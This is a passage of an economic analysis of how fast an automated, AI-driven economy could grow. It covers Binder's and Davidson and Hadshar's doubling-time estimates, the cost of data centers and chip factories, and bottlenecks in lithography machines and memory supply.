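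Binder expects competition to keep saving high. If two countries start equal with a potential growth rate of 0.8, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years. This is a good argument about rivals preparing for war, but whether it also applies to companies depends on how long shareholders will wait for their money.

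### The transition from today's economy

Today's economy makes many consumer goods and services but few machine tools, so it couldn't grow at the maximum rate from the start. Binder has also modeled the transition from today's mix of output, using 71 industry groups. In the model, a planner decides how much new capacity to build in each group, while households consume as much as they do now. Binder assumes that machines can take over all work from the first day, and that structures and equipment are ready as soon as the economy has supplied the resources to build them.

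Machinery and metals double within months. Utilities, mostly electricity, take the longest to double of the industries that matter for growth. The table shows how many years they need to reach each multiple of their present output.

| Utility output | Free labor, today's hours | Robots and computing paid for, today's hours | Robots and computing paid for, round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
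| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Machinery is about 1% of US output, so diverting a modest amount of metal and parts from other uses is enough to double it. Electricity is harder to double because the industry is already large, nearly all its output has buyers, and power plants need an unusual amount of capital for each dollar of yearly output. Binder calculates how long each industry's equipment must run to make its own replacement, including everything its suppliers need. In an electrified economy, this takes about a month for machine tools and 1.6 years for solar electricity.

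At today's hours, with robots and computing paid for, the first doubling of utility output takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. The first takes longer than the second because it includes building up the industries that build power plants. By the third doubling, the mix of industries is close to the one that grows fastest.

With plants running round the clock, a construction lag of four to six months lengthens the first doubling from 2.4 years to about 4. If people also consume half of all output, it takes 4.3 years, and the next doubling takes another 2.3. With only 30% of output reinvested and a one-year lag, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling.

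How much investors commit at the start has surprisingly little effect on when output doubles. In a simpler version of the model, investing 13% of GDP a year in the automated sector doubles total output in about five years, while investing 0.1% doubles it in about twelve. The delay is the time the sector needs to grow 130-fold, which takes only about seven doublings. Investors being slow to believe in automated factories is therefore a weak reason for skepticism.

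### Faster production methods

Binder thinks a yearly doubling underestimates an automated economy's growth, because American companies chose their methods to suit expensive human workers. Robots don't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. Without these, and with construction at the fastest pace achieved so far, growth is 0.88 a year. It rises to about 1.3 if every factory also adopts better management, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and more robots per machine.

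Older production methods could help a fully automated industry grow faster. The von Neumann rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, as companies replaced workers with machinery, which saves labor but requires more capital per ton of steel. When labor costs almost nothing, a 1947 steel mill is a better investment than a modern one. Binder lets producers of comparable goods choose the cheapest methods from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. Combined with most of the other changes, this raises growth to as much as 1.8 a year. His central estimate is between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

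This range is much less certain than the estimate of yearly doubling. The gain from short-lived equipment depends on how flimsy a machine can be and still work, which Binder acknowledges he doesn't know. He also assumes no regulatory delays in these versions, where delays would slow growth the most.

For more advanced technology, Binder has estimated only the limit that energy would set on growth. He sketches a solar power system, including batteries and 1,000 kilometers of transmission, that lasts only a year but generates the energy used to make it in about ten days. Counting the factories that build such systems, he estimates that energy supply could double in between ten days and a month. Robots and chips have much longer supply chains, and he says they could limit growth more than energy does.

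### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimated a similar speed a year earlier with much simpler arithmetic. Forethought is a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The note describes three stages, and only the second resembles Binder's economy.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, watching them through cameras and microphones they wear and advising them in real time. The note estimates that this makes the average worker about twice as productive and the average company three times as productive. Office workers who lose their jobs and take up manual work double output again. Together these changes raise physical output about tenfold. Further growth needs robots, so in the second stage robots build the factories that build robots. In the third, very small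 machines do the manufacturing, because small things can be built faster.

Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how fast robots could multiply. The first starts from US manufacturing, which each year produces value equal to about half of its physical capital and so could reproduce that capital in about two years. Managers with superhuman ability might cut that to a year or less. The second starts from a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. But doubling the robots that quickly would mean building new factories within weeks, at great expense, so they raise the estimate to one or two years. It falls back to about one year if AI replaces the human thinking that might now account for half of the robot's cost. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

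Their robots also get cheaper with experience. In many industries, cost halves after production doubles one to ten times, and they expect one to five doublings for robots. If it takes three doublings, and the number of robots at first doubles every year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on, so growth would reach its physical limit in less than six years. They base their guess at that limit on animals such as fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. They also warn that any other kind of equipment that improves more slowly than robots could slow overall growth.

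The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the estimate based on manufacturing capital. That estimate uses the one-product formula but leaves out wear. They also call the whole note rough, and one passage gives the likely initial doubling time as a few years instead of one.

### What the calculation takes for granted

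Economists who study full automation tend to agree with Binder about its effects. Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to reproduce themselves would raise growth dramatically, even without automated research. They add that automating research alone might not have such a large effect. This matters for the present loop because AI has taken over far more research work than physical work.

People mainly disagree about whether full automation will happen, which the tables don't address. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calls the usual forecast of slow growth an implicit prediction that full automation won't happen. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right. It is also unclear how far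 the AI industry is from full automation today. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay that uses the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, calls labor's share of the current AI supply chain its most uncertain variable and reports no serious work on it.

If everything were automated except one input, and production methods were fixed, the whole economy could grow in the long run only as fast as the supply of that input, however little it cost, as with the loop that depended on scarce specialists. Binder avoids this limit by assuming that his economy can make everything it needs. Because his fixed methods allow no substitution, they are a conservative assumption about inputs the economy can make, but the most pessimistic one possible about any it can't.

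The tables could easily hide an input like this. Binder treats the United States as a closed economy, so an imported machine counts as something American factories could make at ordinary cost. His data on equipment and buildings also cover only about 70 groups of industries, so each of the 398 industries gets the average for its group. A chip factory therefore counts as no more capital-intensive than the average maker of computers and electronics. Binder doubts that chips would be the bottleneck, though he says he hasn't looked into it in detail.

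An industry can in principle learn to make a machine it now imports, but permission is harder to include in the calculation. When a company applies for a building permit, the tables record what it pays its lawyers and consultants. AI can do the work of both in Binder's model, but no industry produces the planning board's approval. Binder noticed a similar gap for roads and water systems, which companies use without owning, and filled it with estimates of their value. Courts and planning offices would be harder to add because their value to a developer comes from the decisions they make.

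The model can represent the need for permission only as a delay, and it leaves out refusals and annual limits on the number of approvals. Its calculations don't support the claim in Forethought's website summary of the same interview that output would double roughly every year even under "heavy regulation". Long approvals would lengthen the lags, and the doubling time is already a year and a half with lags of two years for structures and six months for equipment.

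Binder's model gives some support to his view that some state or country would always allow the build-out. An automated sector that started in a country with a hundredth of the industrial base would need six or seven extra doublings to catch up, which would take about eight years at a growth rate of 0.56 a year. But that country would also have to make or import everything the sector needs, including equipment from places that had refused to allow the build-out. One uncooperative supplier could be a bigger obstacle than the smaller industrial base.

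### When one task in twenty stays human

Binder's main answer to the possibility of incomplete automation is the twentyfold expansion described earlier, in which freed workers take over the one task in twenty that still needs people. He thinks AI would probably learn the missing tasks by the end of that expansion. But at one doubling a year, the expansion takes only 4.3 years, which is a short time to solve problems that nobody had solved before.

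Training people wouldn't take long either. Suppose the missing task takes four years to learn, and each qualified worker can train two others at a time. Once training is running steadily, the number of qualified people triples every four years and grows twentyfold in about eleven. Meanwhile, output grows at a rate of about 0.27 a year, less than half Binder's rate for an economy with no such gap, but still enough to double every two and a half years. The twentyfold increase would take longer if half the trainees dropped out or if qualified workers were too busy to teach.

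AI might shorten the training. In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, a novice with a camera and an earpiece could do much of what an experienced worker does now. If that cut training from four years to six months, the number of qualified workers could grow faster than the number of machines, and Binder's twentyfold figure would be nearly right. So for manual skills, his reply holds if AI can train people quickly, and otherwise expansion would be slower but still very fast by historical standards.

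It works much less well where the missing task requires legal authority. An unemployed programmer can study planning law with an excellent AI tutor but can't approve a substation until a government creates a post and hires them. Even twenty times as many reviewers would not shorten a public comment period or an appeal, because the law sets their length.

A planning board can approve a five-gigawatt campus with the same vote as a small one, whereas wiring the larger campus takes many times the skilled labor. If projects keep getting bigger, the number of decisions can grow much more slowly than output, so a fixed number of officials could oversee a large expansion. But bigger projects need more land, water and power in one place, and they affect more neighbors, who can object.

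## What labor, land and approvals cost in data centers and chip factories

Labor and land are a small part of project accounts, and approvals hardly appear at all. On-site wages for building and running a large AI data center come to about 3% of its yearly cost, and land is usually less than 1%. Most of the money goes to computing hardware. But the price of that hardware also includes wages, and approvals affect projects mainly by delaying them.

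### The price of a gigawatt

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the cost of a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. A year later, Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. Most of the difference probably comes from the change of unit rather than a fall in prices. IT power also covers the equipment around the AI servers, and Epoch AI assumes it is 1.14 times server power, so $44 billion per gigawatt of server power is equivalent to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Both pages give about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling.

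The brokerage Bernstein estimates that data centers cost $35 billion per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). This is probably higher than Epoch AI's estimate when both measure power the same way. At Bernstein's cost of $5.9 million per server rack, $35 billion buys about 5,900 racks, which leaves 169 kilowatts of the gigawatt for each. A rack of this kind draws about 120 kilowatts according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026), and 145 according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. The remaining power must go mostly to cooling and other overhead, so Bernstein is counting total facility power, and its estimate should be compared with Epoch AI's $30 billion rather than its $44 billion.

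On that basis, both estimates put computing at about $20 billion. They differ on physical infrastructure, which Bernstein puts at nearly $15 billion and Epoch AI at about $9.5 billion. Power generation may explain some of the difference, since Bernstein includes turbines and Epoch AI lists no power plant. Nvidia's figure is $50–60 billion per gigawatt, which Bernstein thinks refers to future, more expensive chips.

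Bernstein's breakdown is the more detailed of the two.

| Item | Share of up-front cost | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% | $13.7 billion |
| Networking | 13% | $4.6 billion |
| Other processors and storage | 4% | $1.5 billion |
| Generators and turbines | 6% | $2.1 billion |
| Transformers | 5% | $1.8 billion |
| Uninterruptible power supplies | 4% | $1.4 billion |
| Cooling | 4% | $1.4 billion |
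| Everything else, including building and land | about 25% | about $9 billion |

Nvidia's gross profit alone is about 29% of the total, more than all the electrical and cooling equipment named in the table.

### The yearly bill

Servers wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings, so up-front cost understates the importance of servers. Epoch AI converts each capital cost into a yearly payment that would repay it with interest over the life of the asset. This payment is 24% of the purchase price for servers and networking and 13% for the facility. The total for a one-gigawatt data center owned by a large American cloud company is $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. The table applies those percentages to rounded capital costs, so its lines add up to slightly more than this total.

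| Item | Up-front cost | Yearly cost | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $26 billion | $6.2 billion | 72% |
| Building, power and cooling equipment, land, utility works | $12 billion | $1.6 billion | 18% |
| Electricity | | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Staff, maintenance, taxes and water | | $0.3 billion | 3% |

The electricity line comes from four assumptions. The computing equipment can draw 1 gigawatt, the whole site uses 1.14 times as much energy as that equipment, average use is 71% of the maximum, and power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. (This 1.14 measures cooling and other overhead, and matches the earlier ratio only by coincidence.) Over the 8,760 hours in a year,

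1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours

which costs about $590 million. Bernstein gets $1.3 billion because it assumes that the site draws a full gigawatt every hour of the year and pays 15 cents.

Electricity is the largest running cost of a data center, at about two-thirds of the $0.9 billion that Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives for yearly operating expenses. It is only 7% of the total yearly cost once the cost of owning the equipment is included, so doubling the price of power would raise that total by 7%. If servers lasted only three years, the total would rise by around 50%, to about $13 billion.

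### Wages and land on the site

Around 3,000 people were working at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The project was expected to take about two years and cost $32 billion. If the crew averaged 3,000 over the whole period and each worker cost $150,000 a year, including benefits and overtime, the wage bill would be $900 million, or about 3% of the project's cost. If the average crew were twice as large, the share would be about 6%.

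Van Berkel, drawing partly on Epoch AI's data, puts the cost of operating staff for a one-gigawatt site at $0.1–0.2 billion a year. ChinaTalk's figures are similar. Fairwater 1, Microsoft's 400-megawatt data center in Wisconsin, will employ about 500 people. At $120,000 each, they would cost $60 million a year, or $150 million per gigawatt. Bernstein puts the staff of an entire complex at only 8–10 people, which is hard to reconcile with Fairwater's 500 jobs. If we spread the Abilene wage bill over the life of the buildings and add the cost of operating staff, on-site labor comes to 2–4% of the total yearly cost.

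Data center land cost an average of $244,000 an acre in 2024, according to Cushman & Wakefield figures reported by Quartz. At that price, the 875-acre Abilene site would cost about $210 million, or 0.7% of the project's budget. In two counties of Northern Virginia, one of the most popular locations, parcels that used to sell for $300,000 an acre now sell for $2–3 million or more. At $3 million an acre, the Abilene site would cost $2.6 billion, or 8% of the budget. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts land at 3% of up-front cost, between these two estimates.

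Water costs even less. Fairwater 1 is expected to consume 2.8 million gallons a year, which would cost about $14,500 at the average price ChinaTalk uses.

### Wages inside the equipment

The price of a transformer covers the wages of the people who wound its coils, made its steel and mined its copper. Suppose a transformer sells for $100, of which the manufacturer pays $25 in wages, keeps $15 as profit and spends $60 on parts. The direct labor share is 25%. If the parts makers and their suppliers divide their own revenue in the same way, wages across the supply chain add up to 25 + 15 + 9 + … = $62.50, so the full labor share is 62.5%.

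For a real economy, this sum comes from the same input-output tables that Binder uses. If ℓ lists the wages each industry pays per dollar of output, the wages embodied in a dollar of each product are

ℓ·(I − A − D)^(−1)

where A and D again cover the materials each industry uses up and the equipment it replaces.

Of every $100 spent up front on a data center, roughly $3 goes to on-site wages and $29 to Nvidia's gross profit. If half of the other $68 is wages once every purchase has been traced back to its origin, the full labor share is 37%, about twelve times the on-site share. The true figure is somewhat higher because Nvidia pays its engineers out of its gross profit. The one-half figure is a guess, but any plausible value gives a labor share far above 3%.

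The difference in construction costs between the United States and China also suggests that on-site wages are a small part of the total cost of labor. ChinaTalk puts construction at about $10 million per megawatt in the United States and $6 million in China, and attributes the difference to cheaper labor and faster building. The gap is $4 billion per gigawatt, but the Abilene estimate implies less than $1 billion of on-site wages per gigawatt, so eliminating those wages would close less than a quarter of it. Most of the gap must come from faster schedules and from cheaper equipment and materials, whose prices include Chinese wages.

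Replacing every worker on an American site with robots would directly save only a few percent of the cost. Removing the rest of the labor cost would also require automating the factories and mines that supply the site.

### Chip factories

Wafer-processing machines are the largest cost in a chip factory, as GPUs are in a data center. The research firm TechInsights estimated in 2025 that equipment makes up more than two-thirds of the cost of a finished wafer and labor less than 2%. Bernstein estimates that a chip factory earns about $1.1 billion from manufacturing the GPUs for a gigawatt of data center capacity. If 2% of that goes to the factory's workers, their wages are around $22 million, less than 0.1% of the cost of the data center.

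Land makes up an even smaller share of the cost of a chip factory than of a data center. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, paid $89 million in 2020 for about 1,100 acres in Phoenix, Arizona. By 2024 it planned to spend $65 billion on three factories there, so the land was about 0.1% of the investment.

Labor and approvals matter more in constructing the building. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told investors in January 2023 that buildings and facilities could cost four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. He attributed the gap to labor, permits, safety rules, inflation and the cost of learning to build in a new place, but gave no figure for any of them. Boston Consulting Group had estimated in 2020 that building an American chip factory and running it for ten years would cost about 30% more than in Taiwan. It attributed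 40–70% of the American cost disadvantage against other countries to their larger subsidies. Both companies had an interest in showing a large gap, because TSMC was seeking American subsidies and Boston Consulting Group was working with the US chip industry's trade association, which was lobbying for subsidies.

TechInsights found a much smaller difference, with wafers costing less than 10% more to process in Arizona than in Taiwan. A hypothetical factory shows how far this can be reconciled with Huang's claim. In Taiwan it costs $20 billion, of which $16 billion is for tools that last five years and $4 billion is for a building that lasts twenty. If the tools cost the same in America but the building costs 4.5 times as much, the factory there costs $34 billion, or 70% more. Spread over their lifetimes, the tools cost $3.2 billion a year in both countries, while the building costs $0.2 billion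 a year in Taiwan and $0.9 billion in America. If tools make up two-thirds of the cost of a Taiwanese wafer, an American one costs about 15% more.

That is still above the TechInsights estimate. Huang's multiple may have applied mainly to TSMC's first Arizona building, or the wafer estimate may be too low. Either way, a building several times as expensive adds a modest amount to the price of a chip and much less to the price of a data center.

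### Why approvals are missing from the accounts

Epoch AI takes its facility cost from a construction index published by the consultancy Turner & Townsend. According to the index's *Methodology*, it covers more than 300 projects and includes construction labor, materials, equipment and the contractor's margin. It excludes land, utility works, the client's own costs and professional fees. Epoch AI adds the cost of land and utility works from other sources, but not the cost of the lawyers, planning consultants and company staff who obtain the permits.

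Permits and legal work would add little to the total. A developer who spent $50 million on them for a one-gigawatt site would raise its cost by 0.13%. ChinaTalk's cost breakdown, which even includes water, covers American energy regulation only in a joke entry for developers' "emotional turmoil".

Some of the cost of approvals probably appears under other headings. A buyer who pays ten times the old price for land in Northern Virginia is paying partly for access to power and permission to build. A developer who installs generators to avoid waiting for a grid connection records the expense as equipment. The cost of a refused project doesn't appear in any index of completed buildings.

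### What a month's delay costs

The cost of waiting for an approval depends mostly on how much the developer has already spent. Lenders and shareholders still require a return on idle capital, and idle servers lose value as better ones come out. Lost revenue adds to these two costs only to the extent that it would have exceeded the yearly cost of capital, equipment and operations. In an ordinary competitive business, revenue just covers those costs. The capital and equipment costs are already counted, and an idle site mostly avoids operating expenses.

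Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data center costs $7.6 billion a year excluding operating expenses, or about $630 million a month. If capital costs 8% a year, roughly $250 million of that monthly cost is the return on $38 billion of capital, and the rest is equipment depreciation. The table shows how the cost of losing a month changes as the project advances, with the same 8% rate applied to the land.

| When the month is lost | Spent so far | Cost of the month |
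|---|---|---|
| Land bought, nothing built | $0.2 billion | $1.4 million |
| Building finished, no servers bought | $12 billion | $130 million |
| Everything installed, revenue would just cover costs | $38 billion | $630 million |
| Everything installed, capacity would rent at on-demand prices | $38 billion | $3.2 billion |

The last line uses an estimate from *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that a data center earns back its investment in about a year at on-demand prices, which customers pay for short rentals. This is close to an upper limit, because large customers pay less under long contracts and a new gigawatt of capacity would push rental prices down. The first two lines leave out any profit the developer loses by opening later.

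A month of idleness at the end of a project costs slightly more than a year of electricity. A month's permit delay before construction may cost almost nothing by comparison, so developers have a strong reason to settle approvals before ordering servers.

Actual payments for speed are hard to find. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor newsletter, cites a regulatory filing in which the developer QTS paid $55.1 million to speed up a project by four months, or about $14 million a month. The newsletter also estimates that a year's delay reduces the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt facility by $550 million. That is about $460 million a month per gigawatt, reasonably close to the $630 million above. But the estimate assumes the facility is worth about $10 billion over its life, more than twice what Epoch AI's figures suggest it costs to build.

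Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, model a grid connection, on-site gas generation and two kinds of on-site solar power with batteries across the continental United States. They calculate each source's lifetime cost per kilowatt-hour, then add the value of the computing that the owner loses while waiting for power. The better solar design avoids some conversion losses by delivering direct current, which chips use. It is rarely the cheapest source before the cost of delay is added, but afterwards it is the cheapest in 85% of locations, or 55% if gas plants can be built faster than they are now.

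The direct-current design saves 18%, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with conventional solar and batteries, which implies that its power costs roughly 40 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the electricity bill for Epoch AI's data center would be about $2.9 billion a year, five times the bill for grid power. The extra $2.3 billion is less than an idle site costs in four months. If the servers would otherwise have stood idle, starting a year earlier would save enough to cover the extra expense for about three years.

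That condition also determines whether a delay mainly hurts one developer or slows the whole loop. If a county holds up one building while another elsewhere has room for the same servers, the first developer loses revenue but the industry loses little computing capacity. If there aren't enough powered buildings anywhere, the servers sit in storage and the industry goes without their computing capacity until a building is ready.

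## Chip factories, lithography machines and memory

A data center with power can also stand idle for lack of chips. Chip factories take years to build, and only one company makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Chip manufacturing may therefore be the slowest part of the loop for the next few years.

### From lithography machine to server

An AI processor starts as a blank silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Lithography machines print a pattern on it, other machines add or remove material, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that about 20 of the roughly 70 layers on a leading-edge wafer need them. Packaging then mounts processors and stacks of high-bandwidth memory side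 by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Recent output | Expected expansion | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | 44 in 2025, about 65 in 2026 | About 85 in 2027, perhaps 110 in 2028 | About two years (ASML is taking orders for 2028) |
| Advanced processor wafers | TSMC (about 90%) | About 3.8 million in 2025 | TSMC's yearly investment to rise from under $60 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2028 | Two to three years for a factory |
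| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | $35 billion worth in 2025 | SK Hynix to double its wafer capacity within five years | Two to more than five years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About 600,000 wafers in 2025 | About 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 70,000 a year earlier | Capacity nearly doubled during 2025 |

The machine figures come from Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Epoch AI estimated wafer output by dividing TSMC's revenue by likely wafer prices and adding about a tenth for its competitors. The investment forecast comes from a bank analyst quoted in LaPedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (2026). The analyst also expects TSMC to get 38 EUV machines in 2027, though TSMC would like about 45.

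Server assembly, the last stage, has several competing suppliers, including Foxconn and Quanta. Patel doesn't list it among the recent bottlenecks, though many of the circuit boards come from China.

Packaging limited the supply of AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded, and by the end of 2025 its packaging capacity was almost five times what it had been two years earlier. Memory became the scarcer input. This supports the view that the buildout can grow independently of slow sectors, because investment relieved a serious bottleneck in about a year. Packaging may still be a problem, though, since the data vendor Enverus calls it the main near-term constraint.

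Processor wafers were easier to get because phones and PCs use them too. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers. They could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers. But the supply they can bid for is shrinking quickly, because new AI chips are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which is newer and scarcer. Patel estimates that Nvidia alone could take more than 70% of 3-nanometer capacity in 2027. He also says that when Google asked TSMC for more wafers for 2026, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% more.

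### Why ASML's output rises slowly

Inside an EUV machine, a laser hits falling droplets of tin until they give off EUV light. Glass lenses would absorb this light, so the machine uses mirrors (about 18, as Patel recalls) to carry it to a mask, which holds the pattern, and then to the wafer. The mask and the wafer accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the acceleration of gravity, and each layer must line up with the one below to within about three nanometers.

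The German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors. Each machine uses 18, so ASML needed about 800 in 2025 and would need about 2,000 in 2028. Because the numbers are so small, the work remains close to a craft, and people learn much of the skill by doing it and can't fully write it down. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on these optics. Zeiss is one of ASML's more than ten thousand direct and indirect suppliers. After assembling a machine in the Netherlands, ASML takes it apart, flies it to the customer, rebuilds it and tests it again, which takes many months.

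Suppliers have also been cautious because the chip industry has gone through many booms and busts. Patel says forecasts shrink as they move up the supply chain, with Nvidia planning for somewhat less than AI companies want and some of its suppliers planning for half. ASML once aimed for a capacity of 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*, but it shipped 44 that year. A supplier that had built for 90 would have had about half its capacity idle.

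ASML's caution about expanding can change faster than the supply of optics can. In March 2026, Patel expected ASML to make little more than 100 EUV machines a year by 2030, even with very aggressive expansion. By July, ASML (2026) was planning to add 30% to its capacity in 2027 and considering another 30% for 2028. Together, these increases would bring it to about 110 machines a year in 2028, two years ahead of Patel's forecast. ASML could do this in its existing buildings, according to the investment site StatementDog's summary of the July results call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). In October, its chief executive said that even this would not fully meet demand and that ASML was looking for ways to add more in 2028, according to RTTNews' *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026). Patel's limit therefore depended partly on how much he expected ASML to choose to build.

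ASML also sells upgrades that make installed machines faster, so chipmakers can get some extra output without waiting for new ones.

### Gigawatts per machine

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data center capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes 55,000 3-nanometer wafers, 6,000 5-nanometer wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. At 20 EUV exposures each, the 3-nanometer wafers need 1.1 million exposures, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. He assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so in a year it makes

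75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 exposures

A gigawatt therefore needs about 3.4 machines working for a year, which he rounds up to 3.5. The 65 machines of 2026 can support almost 19 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if they make nothing else. Machines often work for more than a decade, so total output depends on how many are in use. Patel estimates that 250–300 were in use before this year's deliveries. The table starts from 275, adds ASML's planned output and ignores installation time and retirements.

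| End of year | Machines in use | AI chips per year if AI used every machine | AI chips per year at a 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 340 | 97 GW | 29 GW |
| 2027 | 425 | 121 GW | 36 GW |
| 2028 | 535 | 153 GW | 46 GW |

The table's gigawatt figures depend most on the assumed speed of 75 wafers an hour. ASML rates its current model at 230, and a model due in 2027 at 260. Real production often can't match the favorable conditions these ratings assume. But if machines averaged 150 wafers an hour, every gigawatt figure would double.

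Enverus expects much less, 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18–35. It estimates that AI accounted for 20–25% of EUV exposures in 2025 and will account for about 30% in 2030. The gap may exist partly because the estimates measure power differently. If Enverus counts only the chips' own power, multiplying its 25 gigawatts by 2.5, Epoch AI's factor for including the rest of the data center, gives about 62 gigawatts. Patel expects 700 EUV machines in 2030, and by his arithmetic 30% of them would support 60 gigawatts.

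In the table, the number of EUV machines in use grows by about 25% a year, far more slowly than AI companies want to grow. If AI used 22% of EUV exposures in 2025 and its use doubled every year, its share would reach 35% in 2026, 56% in 2027 and 90% in 2028. Early in 2029, AI would be using every machine in the world. After that, the output of AI chips, measured in gigawatts, could grow only as fast as the machines' combined capacity. Computing power could still grow faster, because newer chips do more per watt and per exposure. Patel similarly expects EUV machines to become the main bottleneck by 2028 or 2029.

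These machines cost very little compared with what depends on them. Patel prices 3.5 of them at $1.2 billion and a gigawatt of data center capacity at $50 billion. Spread over ten years of production, the machines come to about 0.2% of the cost of each gigawatt. The ceiling formula implies that fixing the supply of an input with that cost share and a σ of 0.1 would cap output at about twice its present level. The true ceiling is probably lower, because ASML charges much less than its customers would pay. Patel says ASML has never raised prices by more than its machines improved. New pricing will start to show in ASML's results in 2027, but its gross margin is already above 57%, so lack of money is unlikely to be what holds it back.

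### How long chip factories take to build

Four TSMC projects give a rough comparison of countries, using the company's announced dates.

| Factory | Groundbreaking | Volume production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | January 2018 | Spring 2020 | 2.3 years |
| Kumamoto, Japan | April 2022 | December 2024 | 2.7 years |
| Dresden, Germany | August 2024 | End of 2027 (planned) | 3.3 years |
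| Phoenix, Arizona | April 2021 | Late 2024 | 3.6 years |

The factories differ in size and technology, so not all of the gap is due to the country. The factories in Kumamoto and Dresden should be easier to start up because they make older kinds of chips.

It is uncertain how much of the difference comes from permits, labor or experience. Work usually starts after the main permits are in place, so these dates miss most of any permit delay. Lack of local experience can't fully explain the difference either, because Kumamoto was TSMC's first factory in Japan and took almost a year less than Arizona. Labor is the best-documented cause. In 2023, TSMC postponed production in Arizona and blamed a shortage of workers skilled enough to install its equipment. Its chief financial officer also cited labor as one reason building costs are higher in the United States.

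According to the delay equation from earlier, a loop that makes 0.8 of its own size each year would double every 2.0 years with Taiwan's building time and every 2.4 years with Arizona's. Slow American construction would lengthen the doubling time, but by itself it would not stop fast growth.

Estimates for memory factories vary more. Patel says they take two years. HK01's *記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, gives three to five years from groundbreaking to mass production. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, says a factory on a new site takes more than five years, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The estimates probably cover different periods. Patel is referring to the building, while Chey's figure may include preparing the land and utilities.

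Even a plant that only stacks and packages memory can take three years from groundbreaking to production. SK Hynix broke ground on one in Indiana in August 2026, expects to finish the cleanroom (the dust-free production hall) in October 2028 and plans to start production in the third quarter of 2029. The wafers will come from Korea, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Breaks Ground on Indiana Packaging Plant, Eyes HBM4E by 3Q29* (2026). The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026) puts the cost at more than $4 billion.

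### The memory shortage of 2026

Worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to nearly $200 billion, while shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, which cites the research firm Counterpoint. Average revenue per unit was therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier. Some of that increase reflects a shift toward more expensive types of memory, but most of it must be higher prices for the same product.

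Supply barely responded because memory makers had stopped building. They lost money in 2023, and Patel says they added no new factories for three or four years. AI models that handle longer texts need more memory, but prices took about a year to reflect this, and construction started three to six months after that. Patel expects no meaningful new factory space until late 2027 or 2028. Until then, memory makers mainly lack cleanrooms, so even those with spare money have nowhere to put more machines. Micron responded by buying an existing factory in Taiwan from a maker of older chips.

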